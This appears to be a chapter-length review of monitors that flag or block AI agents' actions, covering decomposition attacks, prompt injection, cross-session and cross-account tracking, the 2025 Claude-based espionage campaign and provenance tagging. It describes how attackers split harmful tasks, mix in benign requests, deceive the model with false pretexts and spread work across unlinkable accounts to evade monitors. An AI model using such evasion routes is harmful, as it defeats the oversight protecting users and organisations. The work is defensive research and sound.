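A monitor is a separate system that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. It has access to facts that the earlier checks lacked, such as the address behind "the usual contact" once the agent has looked it up. It can read each tool call before the call runs and check that address, the attachment and the steps that led to them.

The simplest monitor reads one message at a time, so it has the same weakness as a scanner that judges each step of a skill separately. A sequential monitor rereads the accumulated history at every step. Pramod and colleagues, who also gave the formal definition of a decomposition attack, describe a monitor by what it reads, when it gives a verdict and how it scores what it has read. Let σₜ be its suspicion score after message t, and θ the threshold for raising a flag. The first flag comes at

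t* = min { t : σₜ ≥ θ },

which is the earliest message whose score reaches the threshold.

The four-step expense plan ends with the agent emailing a client's contract to an outside address. If a monitor scores the steps 1, 1, 1 and 8 out of 10, a threshold θ of 6 triggers the first flag at the fourth step, in time to stop the email. With θ at 9, nothing is flagged and the email goes out. A monitor that reads only the fourth step sees an ordinary email with an attachment, but a sequential monitor can connect the attachment to the contract the agent opened earlier.

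A monitor that rereads the whole run after every new message costs more than one that reads each message once. If a run has N messages of equal length, the rereading monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 messages in total instead of N. For a run of 30 messages, that is 465 instead of 30. Monitors can reduce the cost by giving a verdict only when the agent is about to act.

### A cheap monitor for split tasks

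In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small, cheap model could do this job. They built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 harmful tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems, each with a version split into harmless-looking requests. The split versions succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average against GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the newer agents in DecompBench also refused few split tasks.

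After each request, the monitor reads all the requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and halts the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. A lightweight model with a carefully written prompt reached a defence success rate of 93 per cent. It did better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90 per cent and delay by half. Chen, Joshi and colleagues conclude that guarding against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

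The scoring made detection somewhat easier. Pramod and colleagues point out that a flag counted as a success if it came at or before the request that made the harm achievable, so a monitor got full credit for stopping a conversation at its first message. The monitor read the user's requests but not the agent's replies. An employee who runs a taught procedure may type only "file my March expenses", which gives such a monitor almost no evidence unless it also reads the skill.

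A harmful office procedure would probably consist mostly of legitimate work, so it matters whether unrelated tasks hide the harm. Chen, Joshi and colleagues report that their monitors remained robust when the researchers mixed in many random tasks. Pramod and colleagues ran a milder test, with a 50 per cent chance of inserting a harmless request between each pair of consecutive harmful ones. With Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitoring model, every monitor they tested caught a smaller share of the harmful runs, but the drop was only 1 to 5 percentage points.

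### When does the harm begin?

Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the flag comes at the right time. They started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences from DecomposedHarm. These sequences contain only the user's requests, so Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of each conversation and invented the result of every tool call. They then added versions with harmless requests mixed in, versions in which the agent refuses, and 2,828 runs containing a prompt injection. The benchmark has about 6,200 recorded runs (traces).

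They locate the harm in the agent's messages, because a request does no damage until the agent acts on it. Each harmful trace has three markers:

- **E** is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- **O** is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
- **O_exec** is the first tool call at or after O, which carries out the goal.

The harm window runs from E to O_exec. Suppose an agent handling expenses announces at message 9 that it will open a private folder it has no permission to read. At message 17 it announces that it will send a client's contract to a competitor, and at message 18 it sends it. The window then runs from message 9 (E) to message 18 (O_exec). A first flag at message 5 is early, and one at message 19 is late. In the benchmark, the median window covers 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for prompt injections.

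Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them prompts that ask a general model for a suspicion score. Four show the main differences:

- The **single-message** monitor reads the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- The **task** monitor reads the whole history and rates how malicious the tasks are when taken together.
- The **action** monitor reads the same history but rates only the agent's latest action.
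- The **quotation** monitor uses one call to a model to copy out passages that bear on suspicion, and a second call to score those passages without the rest of the history.

The table gives their results with Gemma 4 as the monitoring model. Recall is the share of harmful traces flagged at any point. Recall and the timing figure are both calculated with the monitor allowed to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless traces.

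| Monitor | AUC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | First flag in window, split tasks | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Task | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Quotation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

Of the four monitors, the task monitor best separated harmful traces from harmless ones, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 17 per cent of the harmful traces. The quotation monitor had the highest rate, at 50 per cent. With Qwen3.6 27B as the monitoring model, the highest rate was 54 per cent.

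These timing figures are optimistic because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold using the same harmless traces on which they measured its false alarms, whereas a company would have to set the threshold before the real traffic arrived. To imitate this, Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on a separate tenth of the harmless traces and repeated the exercise 500 times. The averages were 36 per cent for the quotation monitor, 33 per cent for the single-message monitor, 26 per cent for the action monitor and 3.5 per cent for the task monitor.

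Reading the history improved detection. The task monitor's AUC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the single-message monitor's for all nine models that ran both. But the single-message monitor's AUC of 0.90 suggests that most of the harmful traces contain at least one message that looks bad by itself. The labels also support this, since in 636 of the 1,059 harmful traces with a window, the agent did something concretely harmful before it committed to the overall goal.

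The model that labelled the data found no concretely harmful action in another 105 traces, so Pramod and colleagues left them out of the recall and timing figures. Some of these traces may be harmless, but others may be harmful only because of how their steps combine. A taught procedure made entirely of acceptable steps would resemble the excluded traces more than the ones used to calculate the figures.

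### Why most of the misses were early

When a monitor missed the window, it had usually flagged too early. Late flags occurred in no more than about 3 per cent of harmful traces for any of the monitors above. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. Under their labelling rules, preparation comes before the window. Two more flags were on steps that were already harmful, so the window was probably labelled as starting too late, and one had no harmful content behind it.

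The way timing was measured also lowered the task monitor's result. The monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, and it often flagged a request just before the agent agreed to carry it out. Such a flag counts as early because the window always starts with a message from the agent. When the researchers used only the scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's timing figure rose from 17 to 41 per cent.

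The exact start of the window is uncertain too. One model, Claude Opus 5, chose it for every split task. When a model from another company independently labelled 40 of the traces, the two picked the same message in 27. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the timing figure by 14 to 27 points for the five monitors in that test.

An early flag on a harmful run still prevents the harm, so a company that only wants to stop attacks should care more about recall than the window. The window matters for honest work that starts the same way. An employee may have a good reason to look up someone's public details or draft a strange email, and a reviewer who gets the flag then has little evidence for deciding whether to let the agent continue.

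Monitors can flag harm on time much more easily when one step is plainly wrong. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on coding agents that depart from their task at an identifiable step, for example by sending private data to an outsider. On 108 harmful runs and 108 matched honest ones, a monitor using GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4 per cent of the harmful runs. It flagged 89 per cent of those it caught, or about 85 per cent of all harmful runs, at the first wrong step or within the next three. Detections were least often on time for unauthorised access (72 per cent) and data theft (78 per cent), but these figures are rough because there were only about 18 runs of each type.

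A set of 847 fixed patterns also caught 86 per cent of the harmful runs, but mostly by matching harmless code before anything had gone wrong. Only 23 per cent of its detections were on time, about as many as if it had flagged steps at random, and it also flagged 78 per cent of the honest runs.

Monitors also tend to stop the agent too soon when nobody intended the hazard. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as monitors on 1,139 simulated runs that build towards an accident or a loss, such as overheating laboratory equipment or deleting important files. The models reread the history at every turn. On average, they stopped the agent before the first warning sign in 46.6 per cent of runs and too late in 0.4 per cent. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped it within the right interval and named the right type of hazard in 40.7 per cent of runs. Most of these models are now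 old. Every run contains a hazard, so the test can't show how often the monitors would interrupt safe work.

Sun and colleagues suspected that alarming words caused many of the early stops. They replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones and counted how many early stops moved into the right interval. This happened in 115 runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 27 for the open-weight model QwQ-32B, although both had stopped early in more than 60 per cent of runs. They conclude that the open-weight models rely more on vocabulary. The result could equally mean that these models rely less on it, since a stop that disappears when a word is replaced was probably caused by that word. Under either reading, most of the early stops remained, so vocabulary explains only a small part of them.

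### Flagging an agent that has already refused

A monitor may also raise an alarm when the agent has already refused to continue. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied each harmful trace up to a chosen point and ended the copy with a refusal. In one version, the agent refuses instead of committing to its first harmful action, so it never does anything harmful.

With Gemma 4, the task monitor flagged 95 per cent of these traces and gave the refusal message itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10. The monitor is prompted to judge what the tasks are meant to achieve, and a message such as "I can't continue because this looks like fraud" is strong evidence of a bad purpose. It therefore scores the refusal as dangerous, even though the agent behaved well.

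The action monitor gave the refusals an average score of 1.0, the lowest possible, but still flagged 47 per cent of the traces because of something earlier in them. With most other models, action monitors flagged 28 to 48 per cent. All these monitors were meant to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless traces, but the traces used to set that limit contained no harmful requests.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on how the company responds to them. Blocking an agent that has already refused achieves nothing, and a company that has people review every flag will spend their time on harm that was not going to happen. But if an agent refuses to run a colleague's skill, the company would want to know that somebody wrote it. A monitor could report refusals separately, without treating them as emergencies.

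### Judging what was said or what the agent does

The task monitor's AUC of 0.52 on prompt injections is barely better than guessing. In the harmless traces of that test, the agent reads the attacker's instruction, ignores it and finishes the user's task. Harmful and harmless traces therefore both contain the hostile text, and a monitor that scores the content of the conversation reacts to it in both. At any threshold that flagged some traces, the task monitor would have flagged at least 63 per cent of the harmless ones.

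The action monitor reads the same history and differs mainly in the question it is given. That change raised AUC on prompt injections to 0.985 and lowered it by only 0.008 on split tasks. Pramod and colleagues found the same effect with one of the prompts from Chen, Joshi and colleagues. When they let the monitor read the agent's messages and asked it about the agent's latest action, its AUC on prompt injections rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma 4 and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

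The choice of monitor matters for taught procedures because the harmful instruction may or may not come from the user. An instructor who uses his own agent against outsiders resembles a user who splits up a harmful task. A harmful skill written for a colleague works more like a prompt injection, since the colleague is the user and someone else wrote the harmful instruction. A monitor that judges actions in light of the history did well against both kinds of attack, so it is the better choice when nobody knows which kind of instructor to expect.

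It still can't determine facts that are missing from the history, such as whether an outside address belongs to an auditor or a competitor. Like PlanGuard, it might also accept the extra email because the skill is part of what the user asked for. None of the studies here tested monitors on procedures an instructor had taught the agent.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts with and without an instruction to think step by step before scoring. On split tasks, the instruction made Gemma 4 slightly better, raising its AUC by 0.013 to 0.036, but the model produced at least 49 times as much output. The same instruction made Qwen3.6 slightly worse with all four prompts, with 38 to 113 times as much output. Small models did well on split tasks. The task monitor had an AUC of 0.94 with a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which supports the claim that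 monitoring can take little compute. On prompt injections, however, the action monitor's AUC was 0.81 with that small model and 0.98 with the 27-billion-parameter version.

### Guard models and the form of a tool call

A company could use a ready-made guard model instead of writing a prompt. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on split tasks and Qwen3Guard had 0.90, about the same as the single-message monitor. On prompt injections, their AUCs fell to 0.80 and 0.63. These models sort content into categories such as violence or fraud, none of which covers an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with a list written for the benchmark raised its AUC on split tasks by 0.015 and made no difference on injections.

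*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven specialised guard systems with 13 general models on more than 1,000 recorded runs in which agents used several tools. The risks fell into 12 categories, from leaked private data to invented facts and mismatched tool interfaces. The general models consistently did better than the guards. Encouragingly for long office procedures, longer runs didn't reduce accuracy. The models detected risks better in the later stages, when they could judge the agent's actions as well as the descriptions of its tools.

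Models that did better in TraceSafe also tended to be better at reading structured data, such as the JSON in which agents usually write tool calls (a correlation of 0.79). Their TraceSafe scores had almost no relation to how well they resist jailbreaks. The choice of risks may partly explain this, because finding a mismatched interface largely depends on reading structured data. Pramod and colleagues doubt that this skill explains their own results, since presenting each message separately, instead of merging neighbouring ones, changed the guards' AUC by no more than 0.019. But both versions contained the same tool calls, so the comparison doesn't test how well the guards read them.

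Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, tested that more directly. They rewrote the same tool calls as Python code or as shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without changing what the calls did. The frontier models' error rates changed by at most 3.4 points. But four of five guards built for agents blocked far more harmless actions when they received shell commands. On one set of tasks, their false-positive rates rose by 21 to 47 points, so that they blocked between a third and nine tenths of harmless actions. The fifth guard, StepGuard, was unaffected.

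An agent can choose different tools for the same step of a recorded skill, so a guard that did well in tests with one form of tool call could become unusable with another. A company should therefore test the guard with every form of tool call its agents use.

### One harmful run in a thousand

Benchmarks contain far more harmful runs than an ordinary office does, which makes a monitor's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. Let r be the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the share of runs that are harmful. The share of flags that are right is

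rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The action monitor caught 94 per cent of harmful traces at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful and a company's agents complete 10,000 runs:

- Ten runs are harmful, and the monitor flags 9.4 of them on average.
- The other 9,990 are harmless, and the monitor flags 999 of them.
- Of about 1,008 flags, 9.4 are right, or 0.93 per cent.

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A person spending five minutes on each flag would need 84 hours to review them all.

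One in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has published the share of agent runs that follow a harmful procedure. If the share were one in 100, about one flag in 12 would be correct. Felicia and colleagues calculated that 60 per cent of flags from their GPT-4.1-mini monitor, which flagged 5.6 per cent of honest runs, would be correct if 8.1 per cent of runs were harmful. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, about one in 60 of that monitor's flags would be correct.

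For half the flags to be right at one harmful run in 1,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, even if recall stayed the same. Raising the threshold does not bring Pramod and colleagues' monitors close to that. Pramod and colleagues tested their three main prompts with Gemma 4 on both split tasks and injections, and in five of the six results no threshold kept the false-positive rate below 2 per cent unless the monitor flagged nothing. Too many harmless traces had received the highest possible score, and no threshold can separate those from harmful traces with the same score.

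A second monitor could recheck the flags from the first. If it also kept 94 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, about 8 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely when both read the same text, because they would tend to flag the same harmless runs.

### Continue, ask or stop

A wrong flag does less damage if it leads to a question instead of a block. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a small monitor to choose between letting an action continue, asking for clarification and stopping it. Their training data mark three steps, which are the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules and the last step at which somebody can still prevent the harm. Before the first, the monitor gets a point for continuing and loses one for interrupting.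 Between the first and the second, it gets a full point for asking but half a point for stopping. At the third, it gets points only for stopping.

Two features of the training address false alarms. Harmless steps greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so Gu and colleagues give the two groups equal weight to keep the harmless steps from dominating what the monitor learns. They also pair each unsafe run they generate with a harmless one that has the same goal and beginning but differs in a single detail, such as a permission or a recipient. A monitor needs to make this kind of distinction in the expense case, where the honest and harmful procedures may differ only in one address.

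Gu and colleagues score a monitor by subtracting the percentage of harmless cases it flags from the percentage of harmful cases it catches. Across five benchmarks, StepSafe scored 53.0 and the next-best open guard scored 46.2. A monitor that scored 53.0 and flagged 10 per cent of harmless cases would catch 63 per cent of harmful ones. StepSafe improves on similar guards, but false alarms remain a problem.

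Anthropic already uses a similar monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks both what Claude reads and what it does. One component scans tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The other is a model that judges each action before it runs, replacing approval by a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), this second component is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

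Asking the user to confirm an action can protect an employee who is running a colleague's harmful skill, because she would probably say no. An instructor running his own harmful skill would say yes, so the monitor has to block the action instead of asking. It can do that only if the history of that one run shows enough of the harm for the monitor to recognize it.

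## What if the steps are spread across sessions, accounts or agents?

One run may contain only part of the harm. Suppose that on Monday an agent summarises a client's contract and saves the summary in a shared folder, and on Friday another procedure emails the contents of that folder to an outside address. A monitor that rereads all of Monday's run finds that the agent read one file and wrote another, and in Friday's run it finds an email with attachments. Neither run connects the contract to the outside address, so reading either one more carefully wouldn't help. DecompBench created similar gaps by clearing the agent's conversation between subtasks.

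With stored skills, it is normal for an instructor to teach a skill in one session and a colleague to run it in another, perhaps weeks later. Any revealing remarks the instructor made while teaching it stay in the instructor's account. The colleague's session begins with the finished skill file and a request such as "file my March expenses".

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case of divided work. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

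The group's software divided each operation into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude wasn't told the wider purpose. The operators also deceived Claude by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Anthropic's report gives little detail about how the company noticed the attack, except that its sustained nature eventually triggered detection. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement. A harmful expense procedure that runs once a month would cause no such burst of activity. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence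 from separate sessions. That is plausible, but Anthropic's report doesn't describe it or explain how the group spread its work across accounts. The case is therefore strong evidence that attackers divide their work, but weaker evidence about which monitors catch them.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping early-warning systems. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so it would have had no record of any work the group gave to another company's model.

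### Keeping a record of each user

A stateful defence uses information from earlier requests to judge new ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested one that follows each user across sessions. The simulated users were either harmful, asking parts of questions that leading models refuse, or harmless, asking parts of questions that the models answer. Both kinds of question concerned hazardous subjects, so these users were harder to tell apart than an attacker and an ordinary office worker would be.

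Judging one request at a time worked poorly. The guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on the split questions, and 0.76 after the researchers trained it on examples of them. A simple alternative is to read a user's most recent requests together, but if a harmful user also asks for many harmless things, the harmful requests will soon no longer be among the most recent.

The researchers' defence keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones:

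1. The trained guard model scores every request a user makes.
2. The system stores up to 30 of the highest-scoring requests.
3. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the stored ones together and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If so, the system refuses the user's later requests.

Suppose a user has made 400 requests, and 20 harmful ones are spread evenly among them. The latest 30 requests would contain one or two harmful ones on average. The 30 most suspicious could contain all 20 if the guard model scored the harmful requests higher than the harmless ones.

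Reading the stored requests together raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the second model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. The defence therefore depends on a model that can connect the requests. Mixing in many harmless requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every model. The models tested were small or old, and a current one would probably do better.

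The defence also assumes that the provider can trace every request to one person. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker might use several accounts, or different models for different subtasks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues reply that opening many accounts takes money and effort, and that switching between them may itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could verify identities or payments more strictly, much as banks must check who their customers are. These measures don't help if the attacker takes some of the work to another provider.

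Taught procedures are harder still to catch because the person who teaches a skill and the person who runs it have separate records, even if both are honest about who they are. A company could also keep a record for each skill, covering every run by every colleague, but none of these studies tested that.

### Linking requests from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related activity across all accounts. It first scores how suspicious each request is, as an ordinary monitor does. It then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and uses the list to group the request with similar activity. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group contains enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious items in the group together and decides whether to refuse. Most requests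 never reach this stage, so about 99 per cent of traffic has almost no added delay.

The researchers divided each cyberattack among several accounts and hid it in simulated traffic from coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8 per cent of attacks while interrupting 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate caught 55 per cent. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81 and 87 per cent at false-positive rates of 2.35 to 3.09 per cent.

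That is a real improvement, but at a rate of 1.47 per cent, the monitor interrupts about 400 conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless ones. Real services have far more harmless traffic, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who uses accounts the service can't connect and combines the answers elsewhere. The service then faces a trade-off that better models can't remove: if it keeps the accounts separate, it misses the attack, but if it merges them with everyone else's, it can mistake unrelated people's requests for parts of one plan.

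In the simplest case, an attacker needs several pieces of information, and honest users want the same pieces for their own reasons. Let d be the number of honest requests, for each request by the attacker, for whichever piece is least in demand. If the service can't distinguish the attacker's request from the honest ones, the surest and cheapest way to stop the attack is to refuse that piece to everyone, at a cost of d honest requests. A service willing to refuse B honest requests on average can reduce the attacker's chance of success only to

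max(0, 1 − B/d).

If d is 10 and the service will refuse two honest requests, the attack still succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Understanding the requests perfectly wouldn't change this, because the honest and harmful requests are for the same thing and differ only in where the answers go.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed a policy to refuse at most 1 per cent of those harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best policy within these limits let 97.6 per cent of attacks through. They gave another policy exact information about what each request would provide, which is unrealistic. It stopped every attack when it pooled everyone's requests, but refused 22 per cent of the matching harmless ones. With a separate record for each recognisable group of requests,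 it refused no harmless requests and stopped no attacks.

The problem is easier when users are recognisable. When the harmless requests came from stable, familiar groups and the attacker appeared as a newcomer, an idealised policy could stop every attack while refusing about 0.8 per cent of the matching requests. When everybody looked new, that figure rose to 17.5 per cent. The 0.8 per cent result no longer holds if attackers can keep trying.

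The tasks and the harmless requests were artificial, so these percentages are weak evidence about any real service. The argument is still some reason to think that a company is in a better position than a public chatbot, because its employees sign in under their own names and a dishonest one can't easily scatter his requests among strangers. If a skill comes from a public marketplace, though, the company has no such record of its author.

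### Harm divided among agents

The parts can also be spread among agents that work together, even within one run. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) studied teams in which agents produce three fragments and a final agent joins them into a program that steals data. They kept the finished program the same and varied how much evidence of it each fragment contained.

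Splitting the program was not enough to defeat monitors. A ready-made detector for prompt injection still had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 when the fragments kept suspicious features. When every fragment looked like ordinary traffic, the detector's AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing.

Hu and Wang prove that no monitor could have done much better with the same view. For a monitor that reads one fragment at a time, with recall r and false-positive rate f,

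r − f ≤ ε.

Here ε measures how much harmful and harmless fragments differ in what the monitor sees. It is the largest gap that any flagging rule could produce between the share of harmful fragments flagged and the share of harmless ones flagged. If ε is 0.05, a monitor that flags 5 per cent of harmless fragments can therefore flag at most 10 per cent of harmful ones, however capable it is.

The bound no longer applies when a monitor reads the assembled program. Hu and Wang trained a monitor only on harmless traffic and had it look for the structure of computer code in the combined text. It reached a mean AUC of 0.874 on attacks disguised in ways it hadn't encountered. But when the harmless traffic included realistic code of the same kind, the AUC fell to 0.09, so the monitor nearly always rated the harmless code as more suspicious than the attacks. The AUC was 0.41 on a harmful instruction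 in plain language, so this monitor would be of little use for an office procedure written in prose.

Access to all the fragments wasn't enough to stop the attack either. The table shows how many of 50 attacks each check blocked with one model, Qwen2.5-14B, when the check could wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless cases.

| What the check reads | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Each fragment separately | 0 |
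| All the fragments, still disguised | 0 |
| Reconstructions that a language model guesses from the fragments | 6 |
| The full trace, using the ready-made detector | 10 |
| The assembled program, with the disguise removed | 50 |

The last check also stopped every attack on three other models. But the researchers had specified which kind of disguise it should look for, and they present it as an upper limit, not a defence a company could install.

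A skill written in ordinary prose may need no decoding, so it should be easier to read once assembled. Someone still has to know which pieces belong together, which is harder when they come from different weeks. Hu and Wang's main experiments used three fragments within a single run, and their main claim doesn't cover pieces joined across sessions.

### Recording where things came from

*Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a "provenance gap", in which systems don't track where an agent's files came from and harm can appear much later, in a different agent. To address this, the paper proposes provenance tagging, which attaches a record of origin to a file or value and keeps it attached as agents copy or change the data.

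In the shared folder example, Monday's summary would carry a tag such as "from a client's contract". When another agent opens the summary on Friday, the tag is still attached. A rule against sending such material to strangers can then block the email without anyone having to find or reread Monday's conversation.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) shows one way to collect the information. The system instructs the agent to state where each input to every tool call came from. It removes these statements before the tool runs, so the tool works as usual, and uses them to build a graph that links each call to the earlier calls that supplied its values. A classifier then allows the call, blocks it or passes it on for a closer check. This method relies on the agent's own account of its sources, which could be wrong if the agent is confused or manipulated.

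Summaries are especially difficult because the new text may share no sentence with the original. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which stores an item's history with it and restores that history when an agent retrieves the item later. If there is no visible trail from a source to an action, the system removes or alters the suspected source and tests whether the agent would still have acted. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5 per cent of the real connections, and 92.1 per cent of those it reported were real. Because it works after the run is over, it could show how the contract reached the outsider but could not stop the email.

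Knowing where material came from doesn't establish whether the agent had permission to send it. *AGATE* (2026) links each action to the origin of its content and to whoever authorised it. The system takes its trusted permissions from the operator, and its threat model includes attackers who instruct the agent directly. So if a skill's author writes "send the summary to our adviser", that instruction doesn't give the agent permission to send it. In an evaluation with 153 recorded attack chains, the system had trouble when values had been reworded and when legitimate work reused earlier content.

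The second of these problems could get worse with time. If everything that draws on a confidential file inherits its tag, much of a company's paperwork will eventually be tagged, and the rule will block routine emails. Removing tags by hand solves this only if whoever removes them is careful and honest.

The evidence for tagging is also incomplete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to outcome. It also found few reports of records protected against tampering. Without that protection, a dishonest employee could edit the tags to hide the connection.

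### Privacy and false accusations

Linking activity over months requires someone to keep records of it for that long. Records of each user's most suspicious requests would probably include some of the most private ones, such as questions about an illness, a drug or a dispute with a manager. Stricter identity checks would make the records more useful, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues note that such checks also reduce access and privacy. People who lack the right documents, or have good reasons to remain anonymous, would lose the most.

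Providers can show analysts summaries of many similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. This doesn't remove the privacy risk. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries. The paper reproduces a prompt instructing the summarising model to describe sensitive topics in specific terms because "specificity is necessary for monitoring". Such detail can help investigators, but it may also disclose more about the people in the summaries.

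Longer records also make a monitor more likely to flag innocent users. Suppose that one harmless request in 100 looks suspicious, independently of the others, and that the monitor flags anyone with at least three suspicious-looking requests. Someone who has made 40 harmless requests has less than a 1 per cent chance of being flagged. For someone who has made 400, the chance is 76 per cent.

A monitor that reads the requests together should do better than one that only counts them. But if it reads only the 30 most suspicious of 400 requests, it misses the other 370, which might explain them. For example, a nurse's questions about overdoses look less suspicious beside a year of questions about patient care. But to clear her, a reviewer might have to read much more of her history, which would intrude further on her privacy.

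Provenance tags can require less information about people. A tag can record that a summary came from a client's contract without storing what the employee asked the agent or why. Tags that also record who opened each file would let the company trace a leak, but would also give it a detailed log of its employees' work.

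## Which checks belong at teaching time and which at execution time?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* sorts safety checks by when they happen. A pre-execution check covers the whole plan before the agent acts, a runtime check covers each action just before the agent carries it out, and a post-hoc check covers the finished trace. Of the 38 studies in the survey, 15 use pre-execution checks, 8 use runtime checks and 6 use post-hoc checks. The other 9 are not tied to a particular time.

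Taught procedures need a fourth category because someone can check a procedure weeks before an agent is asked to run it. The survey counts such checks as pre-execution. For example, AgentProof examines fixed workflows drawn as graphs. It found structural defects in 27 per cent of the 18 workflows it examined, and 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. The table lists checks on stored procedures separately because the person checking has different information from someone checking a plan for today's request.

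| | Teaching | Plan | Run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | The stored text | The planned tool calls | Calls so far and the next one | All calls made |
| Instructor | Often there to answer questions | A name at most | A name at most | A name at most |
| Other installed skills | Known for one user at installation | Known | Known | Known |
| Actual inputs | Unknown | Those in the request | Those read so far | Known |
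| User's purpose | The instructor's description | The request | The request | The request and any complaint |
| Effects so far | Test runs only | None from this run | Those up to now | All that the trace records |
| Who bears a false alarm | The instructor, and colleagues who lose the skill | The user, who waits for a new plan | The user, perhaps with a half-finished task | The investigator and anyone wrongly suspected |
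| Harm still preventable | All of it | All harm from this run | Whatever hasn't happened yet | Only repetitions |

A monitor also has more chances to raise false alarms than a reviewer, because it makes new decisions on every run, while a reviewer judges each version of a skill only once. If 40 colleagues each run an honest skill once a month and the monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless runs, it will interrupt 48 runs a year.

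### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked in 2000 which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps so far and can stop the program. Let p(σ) mean that a run σ is acceptable. The policy must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, so a program obeys the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ it could produce.
- A violation is permanent. If p(τ) is false for the steps τ taken so far, it stays false however the run continues.
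- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happen. One example is "Never email a client's contract to an address outside the approved list." This rule concerns a combination of steps, opening the contract and sending it, so a monitor can in principle detect compositional harm. To do so, it has to remember the earlier steps, and someone must already have written the rule.

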